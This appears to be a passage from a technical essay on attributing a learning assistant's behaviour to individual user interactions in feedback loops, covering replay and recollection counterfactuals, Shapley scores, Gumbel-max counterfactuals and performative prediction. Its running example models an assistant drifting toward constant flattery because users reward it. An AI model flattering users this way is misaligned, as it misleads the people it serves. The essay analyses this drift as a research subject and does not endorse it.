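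Luo and colleagues do not treat the effect of rewriting an example as a measure of the original's influence, because the new response teaches the model something different. Deleting an example can have little effect on the model even when rewriting it has a large one. Their data set was fixed, so they compared types of removal only under replay, not under re-collection.

### Why the type of removal has to be named

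Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they ask how an exposure affects health. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, discusses consistency, the condition that links the outcome we observe in an exposed person to the outcome she would have had if someone had deliberately assigned her that exposure. The link fails if the exposure is defined too vaguely. For example, a swig of fresh water is usually harmless, but a swig from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak could kill. Hernán therefore recommends describing the exposure more precisely until no meaningful vagueness remains.

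*Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) points out that researchers often assume, without saying so, that a treatment has only one version. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that if a treatment has several versions, one person can have several potential outcomes under what looks like a single treatment. Removing Ana's interaction is a treatment with several versions. The average final p without it can be 0.54, 0.52 or 0.5896, depending on how it is removed.

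VanderWeele and Hernán also consider effects in which the version of a treatment follows a distribution chosen in advance. The fresh draw works the same way, so we have to state its distribution. We assumed that the replacement user comes from the same population as Ana and leaves Ben's approval of flattery at 0.8. If Ana's recommendation had raised it to 0.8 and the replacement user makes none, the influence is 0.22 instead of 0.198.

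However, we do not have to name every difference. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that consistency allows versions of an exposure to differ, as long as the variation does not meaningfully change its effect. If Ana never talks to Ben, skipping her update and erasing the whole event both give 0.54, so we can call either one "removal".

Some epidemiologists think Hernán's demand is too strict. He and Taubman have argued that the effect of a body mass index of 20 is ill defined, because an observational study does not show how each person reached it, and exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. On this view, nobody can say how many deaths a year are due to obesity without naming an intervention against it. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that epidemiologists would then study only interventions and no longer the causes of disease. *Does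 Obesity Shorten Life?* describes a rival framework in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes, and interventions are just a convenient way to investigate them. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) add, in a reply to VanderWeele and other critics, that the notion of a well-defined intervention is itself unclear.

These objections are weaker for skipping an update, because an engineer can set a learning weight to zero in the training code, whereas no epidemiologist can set a person's body weight directly. They are stronger for erasing the whole event, because it could have failed to happen in different ways. Ana might have been ill that day, or she might have chosen a rival assistant and recommended it to Ben. No description covers every such detail, and requiring one would rule out a question that people reasonably ask.

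The objectors are also right that some causal claims are true without further detail. Ana's influence is positive whether we skip her update, erase the event or use a fresh draw, so we can say that her interaction made the assistant more flattering without specifying the type of removal. We do have to specify it to give a number, and sometimes even to give the direction. If Ana had not pressed thumbs-up, her interaction would not have changed p, so the effect of skipping it would be zero. Compared with a fresh draw, its influence would be 0.54 − 0.5896, or about −0.05, because a typical user would have made the assistant more flattering.

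### One occurrence, one item, one conversation or one user

We also have to decide how much data counts as one example. Rege treats this choice, the unit of attribution, as separate from deciding what happens to later data and which property to measure. His unit is the occurrence, a single interaction that the model learns from at one moment, in its state at that time. The same content can have different effects at different times because the model has changed in between.

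If a company trains on an item in a data set more than once, the item is a larger unit than a single occurrence in training, because removing it removes every occurrence. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) study a case like this in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* Their software agents store each experience in a "replay buffer" and train on random selections from it, so an agent can learn from one experience many times. They define an experience's influence as the effect of deleting that experience from the buffer and training again on everything else.

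The remaining experiences stay the same, even though the agent collected many of them after it had started learning from the deleted one, so this is a replay counterfactual. Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that testing every experience this way would take about 462 days for one simulated walking task. Their approximate method took about one day. For each experience, it trains only a random half of the network's parameters and uses the other half to estimate how the agent would perform without that experience.

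A user can rate several answers separately in one conversation. If we remove only one rated answer, the user's later messages may still respond to it, so the whole conversation is a better unit for someone asking what the exchange taught the model. Someone who wants her records removed from a model probably cares about everything she contributed.

Larger units are harder to handle under recollection because they can extend over many rounds. A single occurrence ends at a definite moment, and everything after it can vary. But if Ana comes back a month later, her second conversation may depend on what the assistant learned from the first, so we cannot hold both conversations fixed and still let the altered assistant collect its own data in between.

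### How much of the log to hold fixed

Fixing only part of Ben's interaction can turn recollection back into replay, just as fixing all of it does. Suppose we consider only futures in which Ben gets a flattering answer, but let his reaction vary. The average final p is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.86 with Ana's update and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66 without it. The difference is 0.2, the same as under replay. The assistant can affect Ben only through its answer, so fixing the answer removes the whole future-law correction.

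If we hold too little fixed, we no longer measure the effect of Ana's particular interaction. When the answer she receives and her reaction can vary too, learning from the first interaction has an effect of +0.248 with probability 0.4, zero with probability 0.4 and −0.248 with probability 0.2, for an average of about 0.05. This average is a slot-level influence, the effect of learning from whatever interaction comes first. It would be the same if Ana had received a blunt answer and liked it, although that interaction would have made the assistant less flattering.

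### Later interactions have no fixed counterparts

If we fix the log up to the end of Ana's interaction, we know which of her interactions we mean, but we still don't know what counts as "Ben's interaction" in futures where the assistant never learned from her. He gets a flattering answer and approves of it in only 40% of those futures. In the rest, he either gets a blunt answer or gets a flattering one and doesn't approve of it.

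We could define Ben's interaction as whatever happens when he uses the assistant. In the future without Ana's update, learning from it then raises p by 0.04 on average. We could instead count it as the same interaction only if Ben gets the same answer and reacts the same way. Learning from it then raises p by 0.2, but in 60% of the futures it does not happen. In a real product, even the number of interactions could change, since a user who dislikes a blunt answer might ask again or leave. The 57th interaction in the real log might then have no counterpart from the same user or about the same question.

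This matters when someone wants to divide the credit for a model's behavior. Replay divides the real rise of 0.4 equally between Ana and Ben, while recollection gives Ana 0.248 and Ben 0.2. The total of 0.448 exceeds the real rise because recollection credits Ana for making an interaction like Ben's more likely and also gives Ben full credit for the interaction that occurred.

Replacing each interaction with a fresh draw avoids this double counting. Ana gets credit for 0.788 − 0.5896 = 0.1984, and Ben for 0.9 − 0.788 = 0.112. These add up to 0.3104, which is the real final value minus the average expected at the start. The intermediate averages cancel in the same way in a longer log. Neither Ana nor Ben gets credit for the remaining 0.0896 of the rise, because two typical users would have produced it on average.

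### Shapley scores

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It comes from the theory of cooperative games and underlies Data Shapley scores, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as leave-one-out influences averaged over all possible subsets of the data. If u(S) is the value of f after learning from subset S, an example's score is

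score of i = average over sizes s of { average over subsets S of size s without i of [u(S with i) − u(S)] }

Data Shapley gives every subset size from 0 to n − 1 the same weight. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) shows that related scores, such as Data Banzhaf, use different weights. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that scores with other weights need not add up to the total.

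The Shapley formula needs a value of u for every subset, including the one that contains Ben's interaction but not Ana's. For a fixed archive, we can get this value by training on that subset. In a feedback loop, Ben's recorded interaction might not have happened without Ana's update, so the value of u for that subset is unclear. Changing the weights does not help, because the undefined value is still in the formula. Rege briefly mentions this kind of obstruction and limits it to occurrences in adaptive learning, so it does not affect Shapley scores for data collected in advance.

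To define the scores, we need a convention that gives every subset a value. Three conventions work in the example:

| Convention | Ana's score | Ben's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both recorded interactions and learn only from those in the subset | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Keep Ana's interaction, but collect Ben's again | 0.224 | 0.064 | 0.288 |
| Collect both again, and learn only at the chosen positions | 0.0448 | 0.0448 | 0.0896 |

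Replay keeps both recorded interactions and scores each one, but it leaves out Ana's effect on what Ben did. If we collect both again, the scores include that effect, but they belong to the first and second positions in the log, whoever fills them. If we keep only Ana's interaction, her score includes her effect on Ben and still refers to what she actually did, while Ben's score is an average over what he might have done. In all three cases the scores add up exactly, but to a different total each time.

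Another option is to restrict the order in which interactions join the subset. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) explains that the Shapley value is also the average of what an example adds over all possible orders of joining. We could allow only orders in which an interaction joins after everything that could have affected it. Ana would then always join before Ben, and each would score 0.2. If a product updates every few hours, interactions with the same version of the model could join in any order, because those users do not affect one another through its training. An early user would still get no credit for changing what later users did.

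## Is there a single fact about what would have happened, or only a range of outcomes?

Recollection averages over everything that might have happened when Ben used the assistant. But Ben used it only once, got a flattering answer and pressed thumbs-up. We can also ask what would have happened on that occasion if the assistant had not learned from Ana. This question is a single-world counterfactual. To answer it, we keep the chance events of the real occasion and change only what the assistant learned.

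Lawyers often need this kind of answer. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake. Knowing how often such mistakes injure people does not settle whether this one injured this patient. Similarly, if Ben acted on the flattering answer and regretted it, he might want to know whether he would have got that answer without Ana's thumbs-up.

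Replay keeps the results of the chance events, namely the flattering answer Ben got and his thumbs-up. A single-world counterfactual keeps only the chance events themselves, which can produce a different answer because they act on a different assistant.

### Inferring the chance events and predicting again

To calculate a single-world counterfactual, we need a structural causal model, which describes each event as a function of its causes and a chance term. For the assistant's answer to Ben, the cause is p and the chance term is a random number U between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant uses a threshold rule and flatters whenever U is less than p. The calculation then has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

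1. Infer the chance term from what happened. Ben got a flattering answer at p = 0.7, so U was below 0.7, and every value below 0.7 is equally likely.
2. Change the cause. Without Ana's update, p is 0.5.
3. Predict the answer again with the same U. Ben gets a flattering answer if U is below 0.5, which has probability 0.5/0.7 = 5/7.

We also assume that Ben's approval of flattery is a settled fact about him, so he would approve of a flattering answer again, and that he would approve of a blunt answer with probability 0.4. A flattering answer then raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, and a blunt one lowers it to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42 on average. The expected final p is 5/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.42 = 0.62. Since the real assistant ended at 0.9, Ana's effect on this occasion is 0.28.

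However, the threshold rule is only one way for chance to carry over from the real world to the altered one. The altered assistant could draw a fresh random number, and then Ben's real answer gives no information about the answer he would have got. It could also use the old number in the opposite way, and flatter when U is above 0.5 instead of below it. Given that U was below 0.7, it would then flatter Ben with probability 0.2/0.7 = 2/7.

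| How chance carries over | Probability that Ben is flattered again | Expected final p without Ana's update | Ana's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, threshold rule | 5/7 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Fresh number | 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Same number, opposed rule | 2/7 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Under all three rules, the assistant flatters 70% of the time if it learned from Ana and 50% of the time if it did not. A log of its answers and an experiment that randomly assigned users to the two versions would therefore look the same under each rule. The rules differ only in how they pair answers in one world with answers in the other, and nobody can observe Ben using both versions on the same occasion.

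The probabilities 2/7 and 5/7 are also the lowest and highest that any rule could give. One version flatters on 70% of occasions and the other on 50%, so both flatter together on between 20% and 50% of occasions. Dividing those limits by 0.7 gives 2/7 and 5/7. If a court asked whether Ben would more likely than not have avoided the flattery without Ana's update, the threshold rule would give a probability of 2/7 and the opposed rule 5/7. The verdict would depend on an assumption that no amount of data about the assistant's answers could test.

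The answer also depends on what we assume about Ben. If we redraw even his approval of flattery, the expected final p is 0.54 and Ana's effect is 0.36. We earlier rejected 0.36 as an estimate of her average influence, but it is a legitimate answer about this occasion if nothing about Ben carries over to the counterfactual. Ben's reactions to flattery and bluntness might also be linked. Among people who approve of flattery, the share who would also approve of bluntness could be anywhere from 25% to 50% without changing the overall approval rates of 0.8 and 0.4. Allowing for this widens the range of Ana's effect from 0.28–0.40 to about 0.27–0.41.

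### The same average, divided differently

Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging single-world counterfactuals over everything that might really have happened gives the ordinary average effect. The next table applies this to Ana. Each row gives her effect on a single occasion, given one version of what Ben really did, and assumes that his opinions of flattery and bluntness are independent and stay the same in both worlds.

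| What Ben really did | Probability | Threshold rule | Fresh number | Opposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, thumbs-up | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Flattering, no thumbs-up | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Blunt, thumbs-up | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Blunt, no thumbs-up | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

The average effect in every column is 0.248, the recollection influence, so recollection does not depend on how chance carries over. But the size and even the sign of the effect on a single occasion can depend on it. If Ben had got a blunt answer and liked it, Ana's update would have made the assistant more flattering under the threshold rule and less flattering under the opposed rule.

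### The Gumbel-max model

The threshold rule seems more natural than the opposed rule. Learning from Ana makes flattery more likely, so it would be odd if it also turned some flattering answers into blunt ones. That never happens under the threshold rule, but under the opposed rule it happens on 30% of occasions, while blunt answers become flattering on 50%. The assumption that a change never moves an individual case against its overall direction is called monotonicity. Epidemiologists rely on it to answer questions about individual cases, and Oberst and Sontag describe it as plausible but untestable.

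With more than two possible outcomes, even the threshold rule is ambiguous. We have to divide the range from 0 to 1 among the outcomes, and the order we put them in affects the result. Oberst and Sontag consider four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A change in the cause makes these 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose outcome 2 really happened. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and after the change the same number gives outcome 3. If we swap outcomes 3 and 4, it gives outcome 4 instead. Outcome 3 is a strange result, because the change made it less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

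Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Another outcome can replace the real one only if its probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the real outcome's. In their example, the real outcome is outcome 2, and its probability stays the same. Outcome 4 could replace it because outcome 4's probability is multiplied by 2.5, but outcome 3 could not because its probability is multiplied by 0.83.

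Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every possible outcome j a score and selects the highest:

score of j = ln(pⱼ) + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, and uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each outcome. The noise gⱼ follows a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome is selected with probability pⱼ. To find a counterfactual, we draw many sets of noise, keep those that would have produced the real outcome, and reuse them with the changed probabilities.

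For Ben, the real assistant's flattering answer has an advantage of ln 0.7 − ln 0.3, or about 0.85. The assistant chooses it unless the blunt answer's noise is larger by more than that, so it has a 70% chance. Without Ana's update there is no advantage, and the assistant chooses the flattering answer only if its noise is larger, which has a 50% chance. Any noise that produces flattery without the advantage also produces it with the advantage, so the probability that Ben would still get flattery without the update is 0.5/0.7, or 5/7. With two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model always agrees with the threshold rule, because counterfactual stability then implies monotonicity.

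The Gumbel-max model is still a convention, because data alone cannot distinguish it from other mechanisms with the same probabilities, as Oberst and Sontag note. They used it to find errors in a treatment policy, in a simulation of 1,000 patients with sepsis. A new policy, learned from records that left out glucose levels and diabetes, appeared better than the existing one by standard estimates but was much worse. The average over Gumbel-max counterfactuals overestimated the new policy just as much. But they could also use the counterfactuals to pick out individual patients, including the 10% who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The new policy would have stopped treating one of these patients while their glucose was dangerously low. The prediction for that patient was not credible, and checking it against the full record revealed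 what was wrong with the policy.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which write by repeatedly choosing the next token at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a procedure for inferring, token by token, noise that could have produced an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) rewrites students' work by inferring noise for the original text, changing the score that the prompt asks for, and generating a new text with the same noise to keep the result similar to the original. A setting controls how strongly the old noise affects the new text. The setting helps produce similar texts, but it also means the method does not by itself determine what the student would have written.

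For a real assistant, a stable rule for each token does not guarantee monotonicity for whole answers, because there are many ways to flatter someone. Ana's update might make one flattering phrase much more likely and another less likely. The same noise that would have produced the second phrase before the update could then produce a blunt answer after it, even though flattery had become more likely overall.

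### How fragile single training runs are

If we did know every random number, we could train the model twice, with and without one example, and take the difference between the results as the example's influence. Each run would have a definite result, but the difference might have little to do with what the example taught the model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much a tiny change can alter a training run. They trained a network up to a certain point, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data with identical training noise. One type of change imitated a single extra training step, so it resembles learning from one more example.

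Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring how far the loss rose along the way. A large rise, or barrier, means that the two runs settled on different solutions. In small image classifiers, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights reliably produced large barriers when made at the very start of training. Even changing a single weight was enough. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order.

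The same small changes had much less effect when they came after 0.5% of training, and after half of training only a change of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Networks already trained on another task were generally far more stable. This is relevant to a deployed assistant, which learns from users long after its initial training. But on two language tasks, the version of the language model BERT with the most pre-training, 2 million steps, had larger barriers after fine-tuning than the versions with 20,000 and 200,000 steps.

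Barriers do not directly measure influence on a property f. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to similar levels of accuracy, so an f such as overall accuracy might barely change when a run takes a different path. The answer to one particular question could change much more. If we compare two early runs on such a question, we may attribute a change to one example when almost any other disturbance of the same size could have caused it.

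### Influence on a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the trained model as a random draw that depends on its initial weights and the order of the training examples. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of results from training with the example and the distribution from training without it. We can compare the two distributions' averages or variances, or compute the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

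These measures can disagree about which example matters most. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and this point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also looked for images of handwritten digits whose removal would make a network's results less variable without changing their average much. Retraining without the selected images changed the distribution as their method had predicted.

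Other researchers had found that influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is noisy rather than fundamentally flawed. Removing one example from a large data set shifts the distribution of outcomes very little, so detecting the shift takes many runs. If the average moves by a hundredth of the run-to-run standard deviation, for instance, the standard error of the difference is as large as the shift even with 20,000 runs that include the example and 20,000 that don't. They also prove, under assumptions weaker than the usual ones, that after long training, influence functions approximate how each run's final model would respond to removing an example. This gives influence functions some justification even when training can produce many different final models.

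Their data sets were fixed, and the randomness came from training. In Ana's case, training is predictable and the randomness comes from the assistant's answers and Ben's reactions, but we can still compare distributions. The assistant has an 88% chance of ending up with p above 0.5 with her update, and a 40% chance without it. The variance of the final p is 0.019 with her update and 0.022 without it, so learning from her makes the result slightly more predictable. A company that mainly wants to avoid extreme flattery may care more about these differences than about the average effect of 0.248.

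Shared random numbers are still useful for estimating such averages. Suppose a company simulates the two versions in pairs and averages the differences. If both versions in a pair get the same random number under the threshold rule and the same opinions from Ben, the variance of the difference is about 0.012. With separate draws it is about 0.042, so the company would need more than three times as many pairs for the same precision. The company does not have to believe that the shared numbers show what would have happened to Ben, because any way of pairing the runs gives the same average. But the lower variance depends on the paired runs staying similar, and the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that they may not if the change comes early in training.

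### The music market with parallel worlds

Researchers have directly measured the range of outcomes that feedback among people produces. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 people choose and download songs they did not know. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. The rest could see how often earlier participants in their own "world" had downloaded each song. The eight worlds all started with the same songs and no downloads, and each developed its own hits.

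The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, and success became less predictable when the experimenters strengthened social influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

This is good evidence that a feedback loop can produce a wide range of outcomes from a single starting point, and that repeating the whole process can reveal that range. But the worlds had different participants, so we cannot infer from one world's results what would have happened in another if its first listener had chosen a different song. Similarly, repeated runs of an assistant without Ana's update could show how often the final p is high, but not whether it would have been high on the occasion when Ben used the assistant.

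### Lewis and Dawid on counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argues that whether a counterfactual claim is true depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the supposed event occurs. Such a world typically matches ours exactly until just before the event, departs from it through a "small miracle" (a tiny local violation of our laws of nature), and then follows those laws. An exact match over a long stretch of history makes a world much more similar to ours, but approximate resemblance after the departure counts for little or nothing.

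If we apply this account to influence, recollection describes what would have happened better than replay does, because the account gives no reason to hold Ben's log fixed after the assistant skips Ana's update.

Whether Lewis's account gives a single result depends on the laws of nature. If they are deterministic, an exactly specified change leads to one future, so there is a fact about which answer Ben would have got, even if nobody can discover it. But if the assistant's choice is truly random, Ben gets flattery in some of the most similar worlds and bluntness in others. For Lewis, a claim about what *would* have happened has to hold in all of the most similar worlds, so "Ben would have got flattery" and "Ben would have got bluntness" are both false. He might have got either, and he would have had an even chance of each.

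Some philosophers think we should keep more chance events fixed. In an example credited to Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. Most people would say she would have won if she had bet on heads, because her bet would not have affected the coin. The same intuition supports keeping Ben's approval of flattery fixed, since Ana's update did not affect his tastes. It is less helpful for the assistant's answer, which does depend on the update.

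Lewis also wanted his account to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it fails to do so in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. This objection matters less for attribution, because there we stipulate that the log stays fixed up to the end of Ana's interaction.

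In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid doubted that science needs counterfactuals of this kind. He objected that we can never observe them or check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argued that we can predict the effects of an action by comparing the distributions of outcomes under each option. On this view, a company choosing whether to learn from Ana needs only the two recollection averages and doesn't need to know what would have happened to Ben. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to finding what caused an outcome that has already occurred, but warned that the answer may stay ambiguous even with unlimited data. The three rules for Ben's answer are an example of this ambiguity.

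In a published reply, Pearl (2000) argued that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical meaning as scientific laws do. His position is strongest where we know the mechanism, as a company does for its own software. Suppose the assistant's code uses the threshold rule and the company stores the random number from Ben's conversation. If the number was below 0.5, Ben would have got flattery anyway, and Ana's effect was 0.2. If it was between 0.5 and 0.7, he would have got a blunt answer, and her effect was 0.6 if he would have approved of it and 0.4 if not. The company can use the stored number to work out which answer he would have got, but nobody has a similar record of how he would have reacted to an answer he never saw.

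## Does the effect of one interaction fade or grow as the loop runs?

In the example so far, the loop stops after Ben. A real assistant would go on to learn from thousands of other people, each of whom meets a version that Ana has slightly changed. Her effect might shrink with each round until nobody could detect it, or it might grow. A company can mostly ignore old interactions if their effects fade, but if they grow, a few early users could greatly change how the assistant ends up behaving.

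### When retraining shrinks a difference

The theory of performative prediction gives a condition under which differences between models shrink. It builds on the distribution map D(θ), the data that model θ produces once deployed. In repeated retraining, a company deploys a model, collects data from it, trains a new model on those data alone, and deploys the new model:

θₖ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₖ)

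A model is a stable point if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will watch a clip and displays clips with high predictions more prominently, so that the average viewing time is 2 minutes plus half the prediction. A prediction of 10 leads to an average of 7, so the retrained model predicts 7, the next one 5.5, and so on towards the stable point, 4. If the site had started at 11 instead of 10, the next prediction would have been 7.5 instead of 7, so one round of retraining halves the difference.

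Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining shrinks differences whenever

r = εβ/γ < 1

With a sensitivity of ε, two models a distance d apart have data distributions at most εd apart. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point changes. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means the loss rises steeply on all sides of its lowest point. For the video site, ε is 0.5. If the site minimizes half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so r is 0.5.

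The proof, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce, follows a difference once around the loop. Two models a distance d apart produce data distributions at most εd apart. This changes the average gradient by at most βεd. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ, which is rd. The argument works for any two models, so we can apply it to one that learned from a certain example and one that did not. If the example moved the model by d, then after k rounds of retraining the two versions differ by at most

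d × rᵏ

With r = 0.9, this limit falls below 1% of the original difference after 44 rounds. With r = 0.5, it takes seven.

This result covers full retraining on fresh data, so after the first round the original example is no longer in the training set and affects the model only through its effect on later data. The result also requires a strongly convex loss, one with a single lowest point and a guaranteed minimum curvature. Large neural networks do not have such losses. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. Differences still need not grow in that case, because rᵏ is only an upper limit.

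Retraining can fail to settle if the data respond abruptly to the model. In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining alternates forever between 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also emphasizes how quickly a loop can become unstable when the distribution map is not continuous. Cut-offs in real products can cause abrupt changes in the data. Cursor Tab, for instance, has a 25% threshold for showing a suggestion, so a tiny change in the model can determine whether a programmer sees the suggestion. Averaging over millions of requests may smooth out these changes, but they could still matter for a rare kind of request.

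### Stronger feedback, outside data and old data

Differences shrink more easily if some of the data does not depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if a share α of the data comes from such an outside source, the factor per round falls from r to (1 − α)r. A loop with r = 1.2 is not guaranteed to converge, but if a quarter of its data comes from outside, the factor falls to 0.9. If the outside data changes over time, the stable point moves and the model keeps adjusting toward it.

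Strong feedback does not always make differences grow. Suppose that average viewing time is 2 minutes plus 1.5 times the prediction, so ordinary retraining multiplies any difference by 1.5 each round. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds a penalty on large predictions, equal to δ times the squared prediction. The retrained prediction is then the average viewing time divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, each round multiplies a difference by 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the prediction settles at 4 minutes.

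The penalty affects where the prediction settles. With δ = 2, it settles at 1.33 minutes instead. Hardt argues that retraining still preserves the ranking of the clips by their "stable signal", the part of viewing time that does not depend on the prediction. His result requires such a signal to exist and assumes that every round of training finds the exact optimum.

Hardt also shows how a company could measure the strength of the feedback from two consecutive retrainings, provided the environment does not change between them. In the first version of the video example, the prediction moves from 10 to 7 and then to 5.5. The second change is half the first, so each round halves a difference. If tastes or the selection of clips changed between the two retrainings, the ratio of the two changes would reflect those effects as well as the feedback.

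Differences fade much more slowly when companies keep old data, as they often do. Hardt considers a language model that retrains on a mixture of real text and its own output. If 20% of each round's data is real and the company discards everything older, a difference between two starting models is multiplied by 0.8 each round, so it halves about every three rounds. If the company instead adds each round's data to a growing pool, the difference after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.2). It then halves only when the total number of rounds grows 32-fold, for example from round 100 to round 3,200. The fading is slower because the old data stay in the pool and each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

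### Growth and decay in Ana's example

Ana's assistant updates a little after every interaction instead of retraining from scratch, but we can still ask what factor multiplies a difference in each round. The original step of 0.2 would take p to 0 or 1 within a few rounds, so we reduce it to 0.02. Ana's thumbs-up now raises p from 0.5 to 0.52. With each later user, p rises by 0.02 with probability 0.8p and falls by 0.02 with probability 0.4(1 − p). On average, then,

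expected next p = 1.024p − 0.008

At a factor of 1.024, the difference between the two versions grows by 2.4% per round, so Ana's 0.02 doubles to 0.04 after about 29 rounds.

This growth continues only while p stays away from 0 and 1. If the assistant flatters everyone, it gives no blunt answers that users could approve of, so p can never fall. The expected p would reach 1 after about 58 rounds if it started at 0.5, and after about 54 if it started at 0.52. Once both versions flatter everyone, they no longer differ, although both are as sycophantic as they can be.

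The company could pull p back towards 0.5, perhaps by training regularly on a fixed set of balanced examples. Suppose this lowers p by 0.03 × (p − 0.5) in each round. The expected next p is then 0.994p + 0.007, and Ana's effect halves in about 115 rounds instead of doubling in 29.

But this pull is too weak to prevent sycophancy. At p = 0.5 the expected p still rises by 0.004 per round, and near p = 1 it still rises by 0.001, so the assistant drifts towards constant flattery whether or not it learned from Ana. With a pull of 0.06, the expected p would settle at about 0.61 and her effect would halve every 19 rounds. Even if each user's influence fades, a company therefore cannot conclude that the loop is harmless, because the users' shared preference for flattery still affects the assistant in every round.

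### Tipping points

Without the pull, p = 1/3 is a tipping point. p tends to rise when it is above 1/3, because approval for flattery then outweighs approval for bluntness, and tends to fall when it is below. Eventually p reaches 0 or 1 and stays there, and the standard formula for a random walk between two end points gives the chance of each. The next table applies the formula to three possible values of p before Ana's interaction, which in every case is a flattering answer with a thumbs-up.

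| p before Ana | Chance of ending in constant flattery without her update | Chance with her update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.32 | 41% | 53% |
| 0.50 | 99.2% | 99.7% |

Near the tipping point, her thumbs-up raises the chance of constant flattery by 12 percentage points. When p is 0.5, it raises the chance by less than half a point, and when p is 0.7, by less than one in a million. Since p ends at either 0 or 1, these differences are also her long-run recollection influence on p. That influence is 0.12 near the tipping point, six times her step of 0.02, and about 0.004 at 0.5, a fifth of her step. Replay would give at most 0.02 in every case, because on a fixed log her step never changes what later users do.

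An early interaction can therefore matter far more than an identical later one. When p is near 1/3, the next few interactions largely decide which way the assistant goes, and one extra step changes the odds noticeably. After a few hundred rounds, p has usually moved so far towards one end that a single step makes almost no difference. However, an interaction's influence depends on the assistant's state rather than on when it happens. If p starts at 0.5 and drifts down to 0.34, the user who arrives then has much more influence than the first user had.

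### Three factors behind the gap between replay and recollection

The future-law correction, by which recollection differs from averaged replay, is a sum of contributions from all the later rounds. Rege shows that three factors limit the size of each contribution:

- Propagation: how much of the original change in the parameters remains when the round begins.
- Sensitivity: how strongly the probabilities of the round's interactions respond to a change in the parameters.
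- Spread: how much the expected final f differs between the round's best and worst outcomes.

Multiplying the three factors for each round and adding up the products gives an upper limit on the gap. A round adds nothing to the limit if any of its factors is zero.

In the original example with a step of 0.2, Ben's round is the only one after Ana's. Her change of 0.2 is fully present when Ben arrives, so propagation is 0.2. Raising p moves the same amount of probability from blunt to flattering answers, so sensitivity is 1. The final p is 0.9 after Ben's best outcome and 0.5 after his worst, so the spread is 0.4. The limit is therefore 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the true correction is 0.048.

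With a step of 0.02, propagation and spread are both ten times smaller. The limit falls to 0.0008 and the true correction to 0.00048, a hundredth of what it was. More generally, Rege proves for the two-armed bandit that if the step size η is small enough and the probability of pulling each arm stays away from zero, the gap between averaged replay and recollection is of order η². He concludes that replay is an accurate approximation under these conditions.

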